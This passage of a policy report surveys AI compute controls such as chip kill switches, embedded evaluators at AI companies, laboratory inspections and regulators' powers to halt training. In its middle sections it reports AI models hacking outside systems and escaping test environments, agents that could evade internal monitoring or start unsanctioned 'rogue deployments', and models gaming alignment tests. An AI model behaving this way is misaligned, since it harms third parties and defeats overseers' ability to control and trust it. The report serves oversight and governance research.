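An early pause would therefore have to rely mainly on laws and inspections. The proposal also assumes that political will, international cooperation and public demand will appear, and that the technology will mature in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues state these assumptions but don't argue that they are likely to hold.

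### Tampering, old chips and slow redesign

The firmware version is especially vulnerable to attack by a chip's owner, because one flaw in a signed release could unlock every chip that hasn't moved to a later release. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading up to 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would control an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and would need its own recent authorisation. Together they would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. Ion beams can edit circuits, but the most common tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and each chip would need thousands of edits.

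Petrie designed this mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state attacking its own chips as a harder case, but that case matters most for an agreement between the United States and China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips covered by such agreements need only show when someone has tampered with them, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be tamper-proof. That standard is more realistic, but it works only while inspectors have access to the chips.

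Petrie's circuits also have the regulator's public key permanently wired in, so that nobody can swap it. But this means even the regulator couldn't replace it if someone copied the private key or broke the signature method. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, and several kinds of circuit, some of which don't depend on cryptography.

A firmware update is the quickest way to add these controls to chips already in use. In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a first version in three months and a more robust one in six. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary protections against altered or outdated firmware. Owners would have to install the update, however. A government could compel owners on its territory to do so, but owners of smuggled chips in China could refuse, as they could with location checks.

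If every new chip had a licence mechanism from a certain day, and world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, older chips would make up at most 38 per cent of capacity after one year and 15 per cent after two, though there would still be tens of millions of them.

Getting the mechanism into new chips is the slower part. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If development began at the end of 2026, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, and governments might no longer be able to impose a design through a few suppliers.

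### What engineers have tested

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter for AI computation, though some of the parts exist. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the count. Intel sells processors with features that it can switch on after the sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions two demonstrated systems, TALOS and Keyfort, that help prevent an attacker from cloning a device or restoring its memory to an earlier state. Such attacks could make a used licence look new.

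Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a way to slow a chip rather than stop it. They ran parts of language models on a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100 and restricted its cache, a small store of fast memory. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80 per cent but hardly affected how fast the chip wrote the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing instead, with little effect on prompt processing. The simulated chip settled at its new speed in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the extra circuitry was negligible.

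A regulator could use this to slow some work on a shared chip while leaving other work almost untouched. But the simulations covered only inference, and Ma and Forzani assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits. They have shown that throttling can be quick and add little overhead, but nobody has tested whether it would survive an attack by the chip's owner.

### The dispute over kill switches

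In the summer of 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. His *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warns that they would destroy trust in American technology. Reber cited the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. He accepts monitoring software that customers choose to use, but compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

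The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. A licence gives the regulator no access to the owner's data, and Petrie and colleagues want a published design that every government can examine. Reber also mentions medical scanners and air-traffic radar, which a rule could exempt by covering only data-centre chips. But he is right that a licensing system creates a target. Even with thousands of circuits on each chip, an attacker who destroyed enough signing keys could eventually disable all the chips. Petrie lists this danger and recommends keeping backups in several countries. Reber's point about trust is harder to answer. A Chinese company has good reason to avoid a chip that Washington can switch off, and sharing the keys would help only after the two governments had agreed to share them.

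In Congress, the argument has mostly been about tracking chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He was talking about tracking chips, not switching them off. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

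The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered a version for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require features that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not forbid the department to require them, and it also directs the department to study ways to prevent unauthorised use. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noted that under the committee's version the department could choose inspections instead of location signals, in which case the chips might not change at all.

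The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would tighten China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote on the bill that same week.

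## Inspectors and monitoring inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit them in 2026. A chip registry shows where a company's computing capacity is, and a power meter may show what kind of work the chips are doing. Embedded evaluators could find out much of what these tools don't show, including what the company's researchers have discovered, how they use unreleased models, and how well they keep those models under control.

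### What chip checks miss

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute. The chips still draw the same power, and the company's next run may fall below a reporting threshold. An inspector who could read the experiment records would see the small trial runs, and probably the message telling colleagues that the method had worked.

A company can also use a new model for its own research long before customers see it, and the chips then run inference just as they would for customers. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined such internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue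 deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. The power use of such agents would look like that of ordinary inference.

Security failures are just as hard to see from outside. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test that OpenAI had set them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The chips were running tests that their owners had approved, so a check of the declared workload would have found nothing wrong.

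Promises to slow down raise the same problem. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after these incidents. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to identify through chip checks, but a company's job records list each run's owner and stated purpose.

### Whole-laboratory inspection

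The most ambitious plan for using such records comes from two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and figures on compute use.

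Choussat and Khoja think governments could set up this monitoring quickly because the records already exist. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of every experiment and computing job. AI agents could search this material for possible violations, and inspectors could then investigate the suspicious cases.

To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, for example, inspectors would start with the jobs using the most compute and find out what each was for. They could limit how long agents work unattended and how much compute the company uses for internal inference. They could also check that no agent starts a training run or approves the release of a model. They could read the post-training data to see which abilities it was meant to improve. Governments might then allow training for safety or medicine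 while restricting training that makes models better at AI research, a distinction that could not be enforced by metering power use.

Choussat and Khoja respond to the concern that inspectors would learn trade secrets by arguing that the secrets are already leaking. Researchers move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into the network. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up by stealing its methods.

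That argument is only partly convincing. An inspector with a login could read all of a company's secrets in order, whereas spies get only some of them, with effort and delay. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. But an inspector who reads a training log may well learn how to repeat the run, while counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build one. Foreign inspectors would also see where a company's security was weak, which would help their government steal the model's weights.

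The plan has two further weaknesses. Inspectors who rely on a company's records cannot see unrecorded work, and a state could have a loyal team keep its work off the network. Inspectors can also visit only the laboratories they know about, so finding the others still depends on a good chip count. The plan would still make undeclared work much harder inside any company that inspectors had entered.

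### The White House Accord

No two states have agreed to anything like this. The arrangements that exist are American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino sets out its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

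1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
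3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors oversee the system, receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal requirement and leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord to journalists as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

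Banks organise their internal controls in much the same way, with one team running them, another checking them and outside auditors checking both. But a regulator can fine or close a bank that ignores its auditors. Under the accord, the reports go to directors of the company being audited, and the accord gives the government no power to act if the directors do nothing.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

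Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce embedded evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cited the accord and disclosed that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

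In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
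| Access | Close to an employee's, for six people | Embedded in the company, within agreed limits |
| Scope | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and research | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
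| Payment | METR took none for its autumn assessment but used free tokens | OpenAI has supplied METR with access and tokens |
| Who can end it | Anthropic could withdraw access; no US law requires it | OpenAI could withdraw access; no US law requires it |

Like bank examiners, METR has a desk and a login inside the company, but it lacks their legal authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency. The bank can't send the examiner away, and the agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR can't insist on staying or order a company to change. However, its findings are public, while bank examiners' findings are usually confidential. Its influence therefore depends heavily on what it is allowed to publish.

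Money seems to be a smaller problem, at least for METR, whose *Updates* list around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore do without fees from the companies it assesses. Access is much harder to replace. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, and an evaluator with access to none of them would have much less to report.

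Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators can compare companies if they use the same test, but if they rely on their own impressions, any differences they find may only reflect differences between the evaluators.

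### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had begun work at Anthropic before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

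METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

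METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's pace doubled and the contributions simply add up, the company would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI added the other 0.8. METR considers this split very uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. It also published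 a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If METR had published a method that doubles the speed of research, it might have sped up every other company, which would work against a slowdown. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't challenge its choice among them without seeing that evidence. The best remedy would probably be to let a government agency or another evaluator read the full version without making it public.

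METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, better shows what inside access can add. It covers a report that Anthropic issued in August, and METR had also read the private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

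According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of its report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true one might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

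In May METR (2026) had already publicly criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the detail and framing of its questions. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish criticism and be invited back, but it comes from only one company and one evaluator, at a time when the company wanted to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

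### What METR found at OpenAI

METR tested how well OpenAI could monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. METR published the results on 22 October, but they describe the system as it stood on 21 July.

The two researchers found several ways in which an agent could, in principle, have avoided monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports their estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs.

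OpenAI has since said it has fixed all the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI also said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These changes are substantial if they work as described, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether they do.

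In March a METR employee had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and, according to METR, also found several new vulnerabilities. The OpenAI and Anthropic results both suggest that inspectors couldn't simply take over the monitoring that companies already have. If an agent can act without leaving a trace in the logs, an inspector reading those logs won't see it any more than the company's staff would. Before relying on a company's records, inspectors would need to attack the monitoring system themselves, and again whenever the company changed it.

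METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows another limit of visiting by invitation. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The data it first received had gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data and run further experiments. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but METR could continue only because the company allowed it to.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

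Inspectors often need employees to tell them where to look, and employees may recognise a danger long before outsiders do. Basu recounts that, on the day of the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Ten days later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been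 told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that lets in an evaluator still needs rules about model weights and customers' data, and a well-meaning employee can break them. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who saw what happened may well say less to the next evaluator, including about things they are free to discuss. OpenAI decides which conversations with an evaluator its policies allow, and an employee who misjudges this can lose their job.

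Legal protection for employees who report risks is limited. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. A company's agreement with embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap by specifying what any employee may tell them without permission and promising not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. Staff would also need a private way to reach the evaluators, since few people will report a concern about their manager over a chat system that the manager can search.

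### What independence requires

An evaluator with no financial ties to a company can still depend on it entirely for access. The company decides which systems the evaluator may see, how long the visit lasts and whether there will be another. An evaluator who wants to return has a reason to soften a criticism or leave out a topic, and readers could not tell. METR's published criticism suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. A smaller organisation with a single client would find it harder to do so.

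Contracts could remove some of this dependence. A company could commit to a fixed term, so that it couldn't end an assessment because it disliked the early results. It could let the evaluator choose part of the scope, because an accurate report on the agreed systems may miss a problem in another system. A neutral referee could decide disputed redactions. The contract could also cap publication delays, which matters when a company can release several models within a few months. But a company could still refuse to sign the next contract. Only a law can take that choice away, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would do so by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

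Inspectors with more access also become a bigger target for spies and thieves. An organisation that works inside several rival companies could hold secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing publicly available models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Companies can reasonably demand strong security from an evaluator before sharing their most valuable information, though they could also use that demand to keep out an evaluator they don't want.

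Cotra raises a problem that even a perfectly independent inspector would face. Auditors normally check a company's statements against an agreed standard. For the risk that people lose control of AI, she argues, companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. Inspectors can already check whether a company ran a particular job or monitored a particular agent, but whether the company's next model is safe enough to train is still a matter of judgement. Cotra argues that companies should publish the evidence behind these judgements, because researchers can't develop better standards without seeing it.

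## National regulators that could block or halt training

An embedded evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government can legally compel the company to stop. Laws and bills on frontier AI deal with four powers that a regulator may have. It may be able to demand information, such as test results and accident reports. It may be able to require tests or carry them out itself. It may be able to block a release, either by keeping a finished model from customers or by withdrawing it from them. And it may be able to stop a training run before the model is finished.

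Blocking a release restricts a company much less than stopping training. The company can still use the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, and it has more chips for this because it doesn't need any to serve the model to customers. If the danger is recursive self-improvement, a regulator that controls only releases may not prevent it.

### What regulators can do today

The European Union has gone furthest in writing these powers into law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict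 a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU AI Act does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The AI Office could therefore keep a model off the EU market, but it has no express power to halt its training.

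California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but no state official can block a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them, according to the legislative *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

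The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

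Even as reporting laws, the California and New York laws have gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that they count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident. The usual threshold is $1 billion in damage, so a thousand separate cyberattacks that cost $2 million each would not qualify.

China regulates which generative AI services can be offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. Regulators can ask about a model's training data and order a provider to suspend its service. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they provide no obvious basis for stopping a private training run. This gap probably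 matters less than it would elsewhere, because the Communist Party has enough influence over large companies to stop a project without citing these rules.

The United States has no federal law written for any of the four purposes. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to demand reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's own White House Accord is voluntary, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

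| | Demand information | Require tests | Block a release | Stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| California | Yes | Only what the company's own plan promises | No | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Yes | Only what the company's own plan promises | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes, for many public services | Yes | No express power in the 2023 measures |
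| US government | By agreement | By agreement | Through export controls, as in June 2026 | No law written for this |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through safety plans that companies write, follow and publish. This consensus covers only the mildest of the four powers.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way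 to check every user's nationality.

Anthropic said the government had cited national security without specifying the concern. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company understood that officials knew of a way around the safeguard that stops people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been well placed to fix the safeguard.

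The order was based on export control law, which normally applies when someone sends goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or shares such knowledge with a foreigner at home. But a customer who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of these laws because it applied them to the mere use of a model. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

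A legal challenge would also have been unusually hard. A company can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's order as arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company would have had to argue instead that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

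The suspension lasted several weeks. It showed that the government can take a model away from customers within a day or so, without a new law or special hardware. But the order did not stop Anthropic from training the next model. A company also can't easily satisfy officials if it doesn't know exactly what they object to. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

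### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for such a process. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

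All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
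| What the government can stop | Dangerous models | Any release it has not approved | Releases it finds unacceptably dangerous, and models that pose an emergency |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Licence needed for release | Binding |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

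Suppose a company trains a strong new model, uses it for AI research and has no plans to sell it. The company would not need a licence under the MONITOR Act until it wanted to release the model. The FRONTIER Act might apply sooner. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. That version applied to developers in three tiers, starting at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and a company that trained efficiently could stay below the lowest tier.

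The SAFE AI Act addresses this case most directly. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to set and follow limits on capability growth or on development inputs, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as compute would probably be easier for inspectors to enforce than limits on capability growth, because capability scores have large statistical errors.

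The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI over the attack in July. For other violations, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and "due process" for the companies.

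Due process could decide whether a stop order works. Unless a bill provides otherwise, a company can challenge an agency's order in federal court and ask the judge to suspend it while the case is pending. If the judge suspended the order for 29 days, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete an entire training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Federal proposals' treatment of state AI laws has changed quickly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, the best federal framework so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. A September draft by Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state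 laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

US states could also create their own powers to halt AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December California lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency plans to shut down unsafe systems.

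None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will lapse with this Congress in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's proposals for a federal law have changed. In October Politico obtained a draft bill the company had been showing lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

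A test like this might work for a release, but it suits training badly because a half-trained model rarely poses an imminent risk. The danger is what the company, a thief or the model itself may do months later, when an order to stop training would come too late.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. His argument had some merit after the June order, in which the government blocked two models without having to prove any particular amount of expected damage. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

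In November Amodei published an early outline of legislation with five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier of AI.

The outline goes further than the October draft because Amodei would let the government block an internal training run under a defined procedure. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". The SAFE AI Act draft covers all five principles in some form.

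A defined procedure would have to settle what the June order left open: who can sign an order, what evidence they need, how much of it the company may see, and what the company must change before it can resume. The hardest choice is whether to hear the company before or after it stops. Hearing it first lets training continue during the dispute, but stopping it first means an official's mistake could idle a very expensive data centre.

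In an emergency, an American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A regulator could likewise halt a training run for two weeks on its own authority, but need an independent judge's approval to extend the halt. The company would keep its checkpoints, so a mistaken order would delay the run without destroying the work already done.

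### Calls for a pause, and for a light touch

Senators Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin have called for an immediate pause, rather than only a power held in reserve. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders also presented a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

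One weakness of the other bills is that an official has to recognise the danger in time and be willing to act. A pause that Congress imposed directly would avoid this, but Congress would have to define what it was stopping, and lawmakers could find the pause hard to lift if the evidence changed.

Other members of Congress want a narrower emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

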